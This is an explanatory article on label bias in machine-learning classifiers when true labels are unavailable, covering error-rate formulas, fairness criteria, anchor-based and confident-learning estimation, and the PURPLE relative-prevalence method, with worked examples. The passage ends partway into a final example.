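# Correcting label bias in machine learning when the true labels are unavailable

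## Biased labels and the missing ground truth

Label bias is a systematic error in the data from which machine-learning models learn. It occurs when the labels miss or misstate the truth more often for one group of people than for another. A model trained on such labels tends to repeat their errors, and since developers usually test a model on labels from the same source, testing may not reveal the problem. Label bias is common in medicine, hiring, lending and criminal justice, where the outcome of interest is hard to observe and organisations rely on a *proxy*, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Police forces use arrests in place of offences, and employers use managers' ratings, which may or may not reflect performance. Health systems use costs in place of illness. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (Kulkarni and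 Visweswaran, 2026) describes a model that used costs as a measure of illness and favoured affluent White patients over Black patients with similar disease.

*Ground truth* means labels that researchers can treat as correct. If they had enough of these labels, they could avoid label bias simply by training on them instead of the biased ones. Correction methods are needed because ground truth is often scarce, expensive or impossible to get.

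### How a classifier takes over the errors in its labels

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories, here positive and negative. It is trained on a table of past cases, where each row holds a person's features, written x (age, test results, work history), and a label, 1 for positive or 0 for negative. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels on average. With ample data and a flexible model, the lowest loss comes from predicting, for each x, the share of people with those features whose label is 1.

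The label recorded in the data may differ from the truth. The *true label*, Y\*, is the unobserved outcome we want to predict, and the *recorded label*, Y, is the one in the data. The *true chance* p(x) is the probability that a person with features x is truly positive, and the *recorded chance* r(x) is the probability that the data mark that person as positive. Training pulls the model towards r(x), and more data of the same kind only bring it closer. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) points out that even a model with no error on its training data would reflect the bias in them.

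Two rates describe the errors, each stated for each group. The *missed-positive rate*, β, is the share of true positives that the data record as negative. The *false-record rate*, α, is the share of true negatives that the data record as positive. If both are constant within a group, then for members of that group

r(x) = (1 − β) p(x) + α (1 − p(x)).

The left-hand term counts the true positives that survive into the records, the right-hand term the negatives that enter them by mistake.

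Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 300 are truly positive. The *base rate*, the share of a group that is truly positive, is then 30% in both. In A, all 300 appear in the records as positive. In B, only 180 do, and the other 120 appear as negative. No true negative appears as positive in either group, so α is 0 in both. β is 0 in A and 120/300 = 0.4 in B. Anyone who had only the records would see rates of 30% and 18% and might conclude that fewer people in B are truly positive.

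If the 120 are a random selection of B's positives, the formula gives r(x) = 0.6 p(x) in B. Suppose the classifier marks as positive anyone whose estimated chance exceeds 50%. In A, it selects people whose true chance exceeds 50%, but in B it selects only those whose true chance exceeds about 83%, because 0.6 × 0.83 is about 0.5. A person with a true chance of 70% passes in A but fails in B, where the model's estimate is 42%. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) studies this one-sided error with the example of a biased hiring manager whose past scores serve as labels. If more than half of the people in B who deserve a positive decision have negative labels, whether flipped or from other causes, the classifier that best fits the data even rejects all of these deserving people.

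The calculation assumes that the model can tell B from A. It usually can even without the group column, because other features reveal the group. Jones and Glocker write the model's prediction as an average of the groups' recorded chances, each weighted by the probability that a person with features x belongs to that group. Where x reveals the group, the model in effect learns a separate rule for each group. Where x reveals nothing about the group, everyone in the running example gets the average of p(x) and 0.6 p(x), which is 0.8 p(x). People in both groups then need a true chance of 62.5% to reach the cut-off, so B's missing labels harm people in A as well.

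Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of medical image dataset and patient attribute by relabelling 25% of one group's positives as negative. They measured how recognisable the group was by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Below an AUC of 0.9, they found no statistically significant loss of accuracy, since the model could apply the correct rule it had learned from the other group to the mislabelled one. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group's losses grew.

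Free text is especially revealing of attributes such as gender. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the real admission scores (4 to 20 points) as true. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of up to 2.5 points. The model had no gender field and worked mainly from embeddings, the numerical summaries that a language model makes of a text. Gender could be predicted from these embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%, and still with 81.3% after the researchers removed names, pronouns and similar cues. At the largest bias, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero.

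### Kinds of label error

Some label errors are random noise rather than bias, and occur regardless of who the case is. If 10% of all labels flip in either direction, the chance that a case is labeled positive becomes 0.1 + 0.8 p(x), which still crosses 50% exactly where p(x) does. The model needs more data to find the boundary, but the boundary stays in the same place. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, give the labels of standard chest X-ray datasets as an example of mainly random noise, although the noise is highest among the oldest patients, so the example is imperfect. Their examples of bias include coronary microvascular dysfunction, a disorder of the heart's small vessels that doctors underdiagnose and that is believed to affect mainly women. A model trained on those diagnoses learns a boundary in the wrong place.

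Within label bias, much depends on whether the error follows the group alone. *Group-dependent error* has rates α and β that differ between groups but are constant within each group for a given true label. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through the skin, come close: as Kulkarni and Visweswaran note, their accuracy differs between racial groups. A label such as "low blood oxygen" taken from the device would carry different error rates for those groups. (Only close, because skin tone also varies inside a racial group.)

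With *case-dependent error*, the error rate also varies with a person's features. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) examined a public collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 patients, in which each tumour has one outline by experts and one by software. The software produced good outlines for patients aged 40 or under only about 70% as often as for those aged 55 or over. But age explained just 1% of the variation in the outlines' quality, and other differences between cases accounted for the rest.

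Label bias is easier to correct when the misses are random. In the random version of the running example, lowering B's cut-off on the recorded chance from 50% to 30% restores the correct decisions, since 0.3 is 0.6 × 0.5. If the misses cluster among certain people in B, no single cut-off does this. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) discusses a simulated lending example and likewise warns that group-specific thresholds would work less well if the label flips depended on other variables.

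A wrong label also differs from a missing one. The racial biases in pain assessment that Petersen and colleagues cite produce wrong labels, because the patient has a score that misstates the pain. In hiring, as Isley and colleagues note, an employer typically observes success in the job only for the people it hired, so the label is missing for everyone else. A missing label is visible as a gap until somebody fills it with a zero, which can make it a wrong label, as happens when "no arrest" is taken to mean "no offence". A wrong label can also prevent its own correction. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) describes a firm that labels a qualified applicant as unqualified and rejects them, so it never sees how that person would have done.

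### Three fairness criteria, and which labels they use

Audits for unfairness commonly use one of three criteria. Write Ŷ for the model's prediction and G for the group.

*Demographic parity* requires the model to select the same share of each group:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B).

*Equal opportunity* requires it to select the same share of the true positives in each group, that is, to have equal true positive rates:

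Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y\* = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y\* = 1, G = B).

*Equalized odds* adds the same requirement for the true negatives, so that false positive rates must be equal as well:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y\* = y, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y\* = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defines equalized odds and equal opportunity in terms of the outcome to be predicted. An auditor who lacks the true label Y\* uses the observed label Y instead. *Fairness On The Ground* (2021) observes that papers on these criteria often concede that the labels may be biased but rarely measure the bias.

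The running example shows a possible effect of the substitution. Suppose a positive prediction brings further medical care, and the 120 unrecorded positives in B are people who seldom see a doctor, so their files resemble those of healthy people. The model selects 240 of the 300 positives in A. In B, it selects 144 of the 180 recorded positives but only 12 of the 120 unrecorded ones. It also selects 70 of the 700 true negatives in each group.

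| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, recorded labels | 240/300 = 80% | 144/180 = 80% |
| False positive rate, recorded labels | 70/700 = 10% | 82/820 = 10% |
| True positive rate, true labels | 240/300 = 80% | 156/300 = 52% |
| False positive rate, true labels | 70/700 = 10% | 70/700 = 10% |
| Share of the group selected | 31% | 22.6% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly, and therefore equal opportunity, when measured against the recorded labels. But when measured against the true labels, it finds 80% of the people who need care in group A and 52% in group B. Demographic parity, which uses no labels, does show a difference between the groups, but an auditor could easily explain it away by pointing to group B's recorded illness rate of 18%.

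The result depends on which 120 positives went unrecorded. If they are a random selection of B's positives, the 180 recorded ones are representative of all 300, so the recorded true positive rate is correct, but the recorded false positive rate is wrong. A model that truly selects 80% of positives and 10% of negatives in both groups would pick 96 of the 120 unrecorded positives, and the audit would count them as false positives. Its recorded false positive rate in B would be (70 + 96)/820, about 20%, against 10% in A. Liao and Naghizadeh prove the general version for models that select everyone above a score threshold. When positives in the disadvantaged group go unrecorded at random, a model trained to satisfy demographic parity or equal opportunity on the biased data still satisfies it on clean data, while one trained to equalise false positive rates does not.

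Biased labels can also exaggerate a real gap. In the breast-scan study, a model trained on the experts' outlines had a gap of 0.040 between the best-served and worst-served age groups, on a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. Measuring the same model against the software's outlines increased the apparent gap by 40%, to 0.056. Training on the software's outlines also widened the actual gap, to 0.066 when measured against the experts' outlines.

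### How much harm the flipped labels do

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) made the broadest recent measurement in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, which proposes "data bias profiles", short numerical summaries of the biases in a dataset. They flipped a share β of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative in eight combinations of dataset and attribute, drawn from seven datasets. They left the test labels unchanged and repeated each run ten times. The table gives the equal-opportunity gap, which is the advantaged group's true positive rate minus the disadvantaged group's, and the AUC for predicting the group from the other features.

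| Dataset and attribute | AUC for group | Gap, 0% flipped | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Crime (local crime rates), ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
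| German (credit), age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

Flipping a fifth of the positive labels widened the gap by a statistically significant amount in four of the eight rows. In the first, women's true positive rate fell from 53% to 40% while men's stayed at 61%. When all the positives were flipped, the gap was largest in the four rows where the group is easiest to recognise, which fits the account that models learn a separate rule for each group.

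The COMPAS row is not reassuring, because the true positive rates of both groups fell sharply even though the gap between them hardly changed. The positive label there means no reoffence. When all of the Black defendants' positive labels were flipped, their rate fell from 68% to 7%, and that of the White defendants fell from 85% to 22%. The model could not separate the groups well, so it applied the rule it learned from the flipped labels to everyone. With another type of model, a support vector classifier, both rates fell to zero, so equal opportunity held perfectly.

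Ceccon and colleagues also asked whether a mislabelled group is better left out of the training data. With correct labels, leaving the disadvantaged group out gave a smaller average gap than including it in three of eight cases. With 20% of the group's positives flipped, it did so in six of eight, and they conclude that omission can become preferable even under weak label bias. The evidence for this is limited, because in five of those six cases the improvement was smaller than one standard deviation, the exception being marital status in the Adult data. The comparison also covers only 0% and 20%, so it does not show how much label bias makes omission preferable. They warn against using the result to justify neglecting inclusion, but it does suggest that collecting more data from a group, with the same faulty labels, may fail to help that group.

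The researchers computed all of these figures on test labels they had left unflipped. A developer whose test data come from the same flawed records as the training data has no such check, and Ceccon and colleagues see a high risk that the bias then goes unnoticed. That developer has three tasks. The first is to estimate the distortion, which in the running example means finding that β is 0.4 for group B without seeing the 120 missing positives. The second is to use the estimate in training, by weighting the examples or by correcting the loss or the fairness constraints. The third is to check how much the result depends on the estimate. B's 180 recorded positives imply 300 true ones if β is 0.4, but 225 if it is 0.2 and 360 if it is 0.5.

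## Why recorded labels cannot reveal their own error rates without an assumption

The records for group B mark 180 of 1,000 people as positive, or 18%. If no negatives are recorded as positive, the true rate could be 30% with records that capture 60% of the positives (0.6 × 30% = 18%), or 18% with records that capture all of them. The true rate could also be lower than the recorded one. If B had 100 true positives and 10% of the labels in each true class were wrong, the records would mark 90 of the 100 positives and 90 of the 900 negatives as positive, which also totals 180.

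Adding people's features to the data does not reveal the error rate. If β is 0.4 throughout B, a person with a true chance of 70% has a recorded chance of 42%. Every combination of features would have the same recorded chance if the records were perfect and everyone's true chance in B were 0.6 times as high. The two cases therefore can't be distinguished with a sample of any size.

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the observed data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. Without further assumptions, neither the error rates nor the true chances are identifiable from recorded labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes how this affects training. If a developer fits a model of the true chance together with a set of error rates, the two combined will reproduce the recorded chance given enough data.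 But the model of the true chance may still be wrong, because wrong error rates can compensate for its errors. *Dual T* (2020) also assumes that recorded labels alone do not identify the error rates.

### The line that links true and recorded chances

Under group-dependent error, the formula for the recorded chance rearranges into the equation of a straight line:

r(x) = α + (1 − α − β) p(x).

On a graph with the true chance, p(x), on the horizontal axis and the recorded chance on the vertical axis, the line starts at height α when p(x) is 0 and ends at height 1 − β when p(x) is 1. It rises from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.6 in group B. With enough data, a developer can estimate each person's height on the graph, but not their horizontal position.

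Researchers usually assume that the error rates α and β sum to less than 1, which means that people with a higher true chance of being positive also have a higher chance of being recorded as positive. The assumption also rules out the possibility that every "positive" really means negative and vice versa, which would fit the data equally well with α and β adjusted to match.

The line does limit the error rates. Every recorded chance lies between α and 1 − β, so α cannot exceed the lowest recorded chance, and β cannot exceed one minus the highest. If some people in B had a recorded chance of 90%, β could be at most 0.1, which would rule out the 0.4 of the running example. These are only upper limits, because perfect records, with α and β both 0 and p(x) equal to r(x), fit any data.

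Two points on the line are enough to fix it. Suppose a researcher knows the true and recorded chances at two places, (p₁, r₁) and (p₂, r₂), with p₁ and p₂ different. The slope is

s = (r₂ − r₁) / (p₂ − p₁),

and the error rates follow as α = r₁ − s p₁ and β = 1 − α − s. The recorded chances r₁ and r₂ come from the data. The true chances p₁ and p₂ have to come from somewhere else.

### Anchors

An *anchor* is a case, or a group average, whose true chance the researcher assumes they know. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) sets out three anchors that can be combined. A case with no risk has a true chance of 0, a case with certain risk has a true chance of 1, and a known base rate gives the average true chance of a whole group. The base rate works as an anchor because the recorded chance is a linear function of the true chance,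 so the same equation holds for their averages.

| Anchor | True chance | Recorded chance in group B | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 0 | 0 | Patients whom a highly accurate test has shown to be free of the disease |
| Certain risk | 1 | 0.6 | Patients whose disease a biopsy has confirmed |
| Base rate | 0.30 on average | 0.18 on average | A study of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed |

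A case has no risk if nobody with its features is truly positive. One person who turned out to be negative does not establish this, since that person may have had a substantial chance of being positive. In the medical examples, the test or biopsy result must therefore be one of the features or identify a type of patient that the features can describe. The base rate must be for the group in question, so a national figure for undiagnosed heart attacks determines the line for B only if B resembles the national population.

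Any two of the three anchors suffice. In group B:

- No risk and certain risk give the two ends of the line directly, so α = 0 and β = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.
- No risk and the base rate give a slope of 0.18/0.30 = 0.6. With α = 0, β is again 0.4.
- Certain risk and the base rate give a slope of (0.6 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.6. The line then starts at 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so α = 0 and β = 0.4.

A researcher who knows one of the error rates needs only one anchor, but it must provide information that the known rate does not. For example, a hospital that confirms every positive diagnosis in the laboratory might take α to be 0. Adding a case with no risk would not help, because it also gives only the left-hand end of the line. Likewise, a case with certain risk adds nothing to a known β. The base rate can serve as the anchor with either known rate.

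A single anchor leaves many pairs of error rates possible. If all we know about B is that its base rate is 30%, then α = 0 and β = 0.4 fit the records, but so do α = 0.06 and β = 0.54. In the second case, 138 of the 300 true positives and 42 of the 700 true negatives are recorded as positive, which gives the same total of 180.

This account lets error rates vary by group, whereas Guerdan and colleagues let them vary with a decision, such as whether a patient joins a care programme. The algebra is the same, but if error rates vary with such a decision, a single β for a group can hide very different rates within it. Guerdan and colleagues re-analysed a synthetic copy of the data behind a well-known audit of medical costs as a proxy for need, using active chronic conditions as the measure of true need. Costs missed 39% of high-need patients outside the programme but only 13% of those enrolled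 in it. They also wrongly marked 37% of the other patients outside the programme as high-need, and 64% of those inside. Closer supervision may explain the difference, since enrolled patients run up more costs. However, only 452 of the 48,784 patients were enrolled, and enrolment was not random, so the programme itself may not be the cause.

### Estimating the rates from the lowest and highest scores

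The no-risk and certain-risk anchors lead to a simple procedure, which needs no information about any particular person. If somebody in the group has a true chance of 0, that person also has the lowest recorded chance, and it equals α. If somebody has a true chance of 1, that person has the highest recorded chance, and it equals 1 − β. Guerdan and colleagues estimate the rates as follows, here written for groups:

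1. Split the group's data into two halves.
2. On one half, train a model to predict the recorded label from the features. Its scores are estimates of r(x).
3. Apply the model to the other half. Take the lowest score as α, and one minus the highest score as β.
4. Swap the two halves, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average the results.

Using separate halves prevents the model from scoring people whose labels it was trained on. A different pair of anchors changes only the calculation in step 3. If scores in group B ran from 0 to 0.6, they would give the correct values, α = 0 and β = 0.4.

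One weakness is that each estimate depends on a single extreme score. If the model mistakenly gave one person in B a score of 0.95, the estimate of β would fall from 0.4 to 0.05. Even with true anchors, the estimates can be wrong if the model estimates r(x) poorly at the extremes, where there may be few people to learn from.

A more serious problem arises if nobody in the group has a true chance of 1. Write m for the highest true chance. The highest recorded chance is then α + (1 − α − β)m, and the procedure estimates the missed-positive rate as

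β + (1 − α − β)(1 − m).

The estimate is too high whenever m is below 1, because the procedure attributes the whole gap between the highest score and 1 to missing labels, although part of it is real uncertainty about the outcome. If m is 0.85 in group B, the highest recorded chance is 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51, so the estimate of β is 0.49. Dividing the 180 recorded positives by 0.51 then gives an estimate of 353 true positives, when there are 300. With the same m in group A, which has no label errors, the procedure would estimate β at 0.15 and again give 353 true positives.

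Guerdan and colleagues found that the certain-risk anchor failed in data from Oregon's 2008 health insurance lottery, where they predicted whether people would receive a diagnosis of a chronic condition. They treated the diagnoses in the data as true, trained a model on them, and looked at its highest and lowest predictions. Someone who has only the recorded labels cannot make this check. The lowest predictions were practically 0, which supports the no-risk anchor, but the highest were only about 0.85 for people without the offer of insurance and 0.81 for people with it. The certain-risk anchor also failed in their second dataset, on unemployment, and corrections that relied on it did poorly.

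Many outcomes in disputes about fairness are of this kind, since no personal history makes a future offence certain and no CV guarantees success in a job. For these outcomes, one minus the highest score is better treated as the upper limit on β derived above than as an estimate of β. If the highest score in group B is 0.51, β for that group could be anything from 0 to 0.49.

### Confident learning

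Confident learning replaces the extreme scores with counts of individual labels that look wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, developed it for data with any number of classes and tested it mainly on collections of photographs. Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, apply it within each group to obtain separate error rates. With two classes, the steps for one group are:

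1. Train a model on the recorded labels and use it to give each person a probability of being positive and a probability of being negative. Northcutt and colleagues use cross-validation, so that the model never scores people it was trained on.
2. Set a threshold for each class. The positive threshold is the average positive probability among people recorded as positive. The negative threshold is the average negative probability among people recorded as negative.
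3. Count people as truly positive if their positive probability reaches the positive threshold, and as truly negative if their negative probability reaches the negative threshold. Leave out anyone who reaches neither.
4. Arrange the counts in a table by recorded label and presumed true label. Scale up each row so that it adds up to the number of people who actually have that recorded label.
5. Calculate the error rates from the scaled table.

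Suppose the features in group B separate true positives from true negatives well. True positives then score close to 0.6, because the records capture 60% of them, and true negatives score close to 0. The positive threshold is about 0.6. The negative threshold is about 0.91, which is the average negative probability across 700 true negatives (near 1 each) and 120 missed positives (near 0.4 each). The scores vary a little, so suppose three quarters of the people reach the threshold for their true class.

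| Recorded label | People | Counted as truly positive | Counted as truly negative | Counted as neither | Truly positive, scaled | Truly negative, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 135 | 0 | 45 | 180 | 0 |
| Negative | 820 | 90 | 525 | 205 | 120 | 700 |

The missed-positive rate is the share of presumed positives recorded as negative, 120/(180 + 120) = 0.4. The false-record rate is 0/(0 + 700) = 0. The table also gives a base rate of 300/1,000, or 30%, and all three figures are correct.

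Each group also needs its own thresholds. In the example, true positives would score close to 1 in group A and close to 0.6 in group B. A positive threshold averaged over both groups' recorded positives would be (300 × 1 + 180 × 0.6)/480 = 0.85, which is too high for B's true positives to reach.

The thresholds are averages, so one stray score has little influence on them. They also adjust for a model's general overconfidence in one class, because that class's threshold rises with its scores.

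#### Hard cases that look like wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues prove that their counts are exact in the ideal case, where a person's score depends only on the true class, so that all true positives have one score and all true negatives another. They also prove that the counts remain exact when individual scores differ from these values, provided that none crosses a threshold it should not cross. This condition is plausible for photographs, which usually show clearly whether an animal is a dog or a fox, but much less plausible for outcomes that the features only partly predict.

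In another version of group A, all labels are correct but the features are less informative. There are 400 people with a 60% true chance of being positive, and 240 of them are positive. The other 600 have a 10% chance, and 60 of them are positive. The group therefore has the usual 300 positives, all recorded. The positive threshold is (240 × 0.6 + 60 × 0.1)/300 = 0.5, and the negative threshold is (160 × 0.4 + 540 × 0.9)/700, or about 0.79. Everyone reaches exactly one threshold, so the table needs no scaling.

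| Recorded label | People | Counted as truly positive | Counted as truly negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Negative | 700 | 160 | 540 |

The estimates are β = 160/400 = 0.4 and α = 60/600 = 0.1, although every label is correct. The 160 supposed missed positives had a 60% chance of being positive but turned out to be negative. Confident learning treats everyone with a high score as positive, so it counts the correct negative labels in that group as errors. Taking the lowest score as α and one minus the highest score as β gives the same estimates here, 0.1 and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

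A better algorithm could not avoid the mistake using these labels alone. If 60% of people with the same features are recorded as positive, it may be that 60% are truly positive and all of those are recorded, or that all are truly positive and only 60% are recorded. The labels are the same in both cases, as they were for group B as a whole.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests this happens in practice. They took the Adult income data, added no errors to the labels, and trained a model with a loss corrected for the error rates estimated by confident learning. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.0%, and the largest difference between men's and women's true or false positive rates grew from 0.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Estimates of zero would have left the training unchanged, so some of the estimates must have been above zero. Some of the original labels may really be wrong, since nobody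 has verified them, but Wang and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the estimation step.

### Errors that vary with a person's features

Hard cases make the estimate of β too large, but errors that depend on the case can make it too small. Suppose again that B's 120 unrecorded positives are people who seldom see a doctor, that the other 180 see one regularly, and that the features clearly distinguish the two groups. The model learns the pattern of the errors, so its scores agree with the recorded labels. They are near 1 for the 180 regular patients and near 0 for everyone else, including the 120. Both thresholds are then close to 1, and confident learning counts 180 true positives and 820 true negatives, which gives an estimate of 0 for β. The method based on the highest score gives the same estimate, because that score is now close to 1. The true β is still 0.4 on average, but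 it is 0 for positives who see a doctor regularly and 1 for those who seldom do.

The straight line no longer applies to such a group, because its slope and starting point can change with x. An anchor then gives the error rates only for people who share its features. For example, doctors have examined biopsied patients closely, so the error rate among these patients is a poor estimate of how often the disease goes unrecorded in people who avoid doctors.

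*InstanT* (2023) sets out a proof by Liu and colleagues that case-dependent error rates are identifiable from three independent recorded labels per case, but not from two. For example, suppose two assessors with the same error rates independently label people who all have the same features. Each marks 30% of them as positive, and both agree on positive for 18%. These figures fit a true chance of being positive of 50% with β = 0.4 and α = 0, but they also fit a true chance of 20% with β = 0.1 and α = 0.15. There are three unknowns, and two assessors supply only two distinct figures. A third assessor would distinguish the two scenarios, because all three would agree on positive for 10.8% of people in the first and 14.9% in the second.

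Independence here means that, among people with the same features and the same true label, one assessor's mistake does not make another's more likely. Independence fails if the assessors read the same misleading file. And many datasets, such as arrest records, contain only one label per person.

When each case has only one label, researchers need other restrictions. The most widely used assumption, according to *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021), is that errors do not depend on the features once the true label is given. Methods that drop this assumption replace it with something else, such as a cap on the error rates, a rule that ties errors to particular parts of a case, or extra information about the rates.

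### Detecting the direction of bias in image outlines

Confident learning may still be useful as a warning sign where it cannot estimate error rates reliably. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (Parikh, Frank and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to image segmentation, the task of marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. Each pixel's recorded label places it inside or outside the object, and together these labels form a mask. Wrong labels tend to lie along the object's edge, so the errors are case-dependent and the theory behind confident learning does not strictly apply.

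The researchers trained models on the recorded masks and scored each image with a model that had not seen it. They used all the images to calculate one threshold for "inside" and one for "outside", and flagged a pixel if the model confidently disagreed with its recorded label. For each image, they divided the number of flagged pixels by the combined area of the recorded mask and the model's mask, so that a large background would not lower the result. They then averaged the results within each group.

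To find the direction of the errors, they separated the flagged pixels into two sets. Excess pixels are inside the recorded mask but outside the model's, and deficit pixels are the reverse. They subtracted the number of deficit pixels from the number of excess pixels and divided by the same area to get a score between −1 and 1. A negative score suggests that the recorded masks are too small, and a positive score suggests that they are too large.

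The clearest results come from 30,000 images of faces, in which the researchers shrank the masks for some of the women and left the men's masks alone. The rate of flagged pixels for men stayed between 2.7% and 3.3%. For women it rose from 3.1% with no shrunken masks to 9.3% when a quarter were shrunken and 15.0% when half were. With half the masks shrunken, the direction score for women was −6.1%, correctly indicating masks that were too small. When the researchers enlarged masks instead, the score was +1.1%, also in the right direction. Making the model's probabilities artificially more or less extreme barely changed the gap between the groups, as expected, because the thresholds move with the scores.

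The signal weakened as the bias worsened. The table compares the rate of flagged pixels over all images with a check that required the correct masks, which an auditor would not normally have.

| Share of women's masks shrunken | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged pixels, recorded masks, all images | 2.1% | 5.1% | 7.6% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| Model's confident disagreement with correct masks, women | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.0% | 15.4% | 18.4% |

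When all the women's masks were shrunk, the audit flagged only slightly more pixels than when none were, even though the model's outlines for women were at their worst. The model had learned to draw smaller outlines for women, so its outlines matched the faulty masks. A low rate of flagged pixels can therefore mean that the labels are either accurate or consistently wrong.

The audit also failed when both groups had errors. A smaller experiment simulated four annotators, three of whom drew masks that were too small by different amounts. These three supplied 85% of the women's masks and 65% of the men's. The audit flagged the two groups at almost equal rates, with a ratio of 0.98, and the direction score for women was slightly positive when it should have been negative.

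Results on other images were harder to interpret. The researchers tinted some microscope images of cells and gave the tinted ones masks that were about 4% too large. The flagged rate for tinted images hardly changed, from 10.2% with the original, tighter masks to 10.0% with the larger ones. Even with the tighter masks, it was higher than the 7.6% for untinted images. In photographs of skin lesions, the flagged rate was 13.9% for lighter skin and 27.2% for darker skin before the researchers altered anything. The direction score suggested that the masks for darker skin were too small. But lesions on darker skin may be harder to outline in these photographs, and Parikh and colleagues conclude that existing differences in difficulty or annotation style outweighed the bias they added. They recommend treating the measures as indicators of possible label bias and having experts inspect the masks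 before anyone decides which group has the more reliable labels.

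## Estimating how much more one group is under-recorded than another

Some questions about label bias require only a comparison between groups. A health service dividing its money between two groups may want to know which has more illness and by what factor. An auditor may want to know whether the records capture half as many cases in one group as in the other. Researchers can sometimes estimate such ratios even when the error rates are not identifiable.

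### Positive and unlabelled data

The methods in this section use records in which every positive is true but some negatives are missed positives. In the running example, group B's recorded negatives include the 120 missed positives. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, because it treats the recorded negatives as unlabelled. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2024) gives an example from prostate cancer research, where 20% to 40% of a supposedly healthy comparison group had latent cancer. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) gives another from surveys about undeclared work, where people who answer "yes" are the positives and those who answer "no" or decline to answer are the unlabelled group.

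If no negatives are recorded as positives, α is 0 and the recorded chance is r(x) = c p(x), where c = 1 − β is the recording rate, the share of true positives that the records capture. Most methods assume that c is the same for every true positive. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that under this assumption a developer who knows c can train a model on the recorded labels and divide its output by c.

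Finding c is difficult. Many methods assume that the data include some people who are certain to be positive, which is the same assumption as the certain-risk anchor. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, object that symptoms rarely make it certain that someone has a condition. Doctors correctly diagnose only about 25% of intimate partner violence cases, and signs such as pregnancy complications have many other possible causes.

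### The PURPLE method

Their alternative is PURPLE, short for Positive Unlabeled Relative Prevalence Estimator. An earlier version appeared in Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*. PURPLE does not try to find each group's base rate, only the ratio between them. It makes three assumptions:

1. There are no false positives, so everyone with a positive label is truly positive.
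2. Recording is random within each group. All true positives in a group have the same chance of entering the records, though this chance may differ between groups.
3. Equal features mean equal risk. Two people with the same features have the same true chance, whichever groups they belong to.

The first two assumptions amount to group-dependent error with α = 0. The third replaces the certain positives. It allows the groups' base rates to differ, but only because the groups have different mixes of features.

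Without any of these assumptions, the recorded chance for a person in group g with features x is

r_g(x) = c_g(x) p_g(x) + α_g(x) (1 − p_g(x)).

The first assumption removes the right-hand term. The second replaces c_g(x) with one number for the group, c_g, and the third replaces p_g(x) with a function p(x) that all groups share. This leaves

r_g(x) = c_g p(x).

As before, the data do not show how to divide the left-hand side between the two factors. The best an analyst can do is estimate k p(x), where k is an unknown constant that is the same for everyone. But a group's base rate is the average of p(x) over its members, so

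base rate of group 2 / base rate of group 1 = (average of k p(x) in group 2) / (average of k p(x) in group 1).

The constant appears in both averages and cancels. It also cancels in the ratio of the recording rates, which measures how much more one group is under-recorded than the other. (One equation in the 2021 paper prints the ratio of base rates upside down, but a later equation has it right.)

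Shanmugam and colleagues model p(x) with a logistic regression and each group's recording rate with a single number between 0 and 1. They adjust both until their product predicts the recorded labels as well as possible. They then average the logistic regression's output within each group and divide one average by the other.

### A worked example

Suppose that people with mild symptoms of a condition have a true chance of 0.1 and people with severe symptoms have a true chance of 0.5. Group 1 is 80% mild and group 2 is 50% mild. The records capture 80% of the true positives in group 1 and 40% in group 2. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

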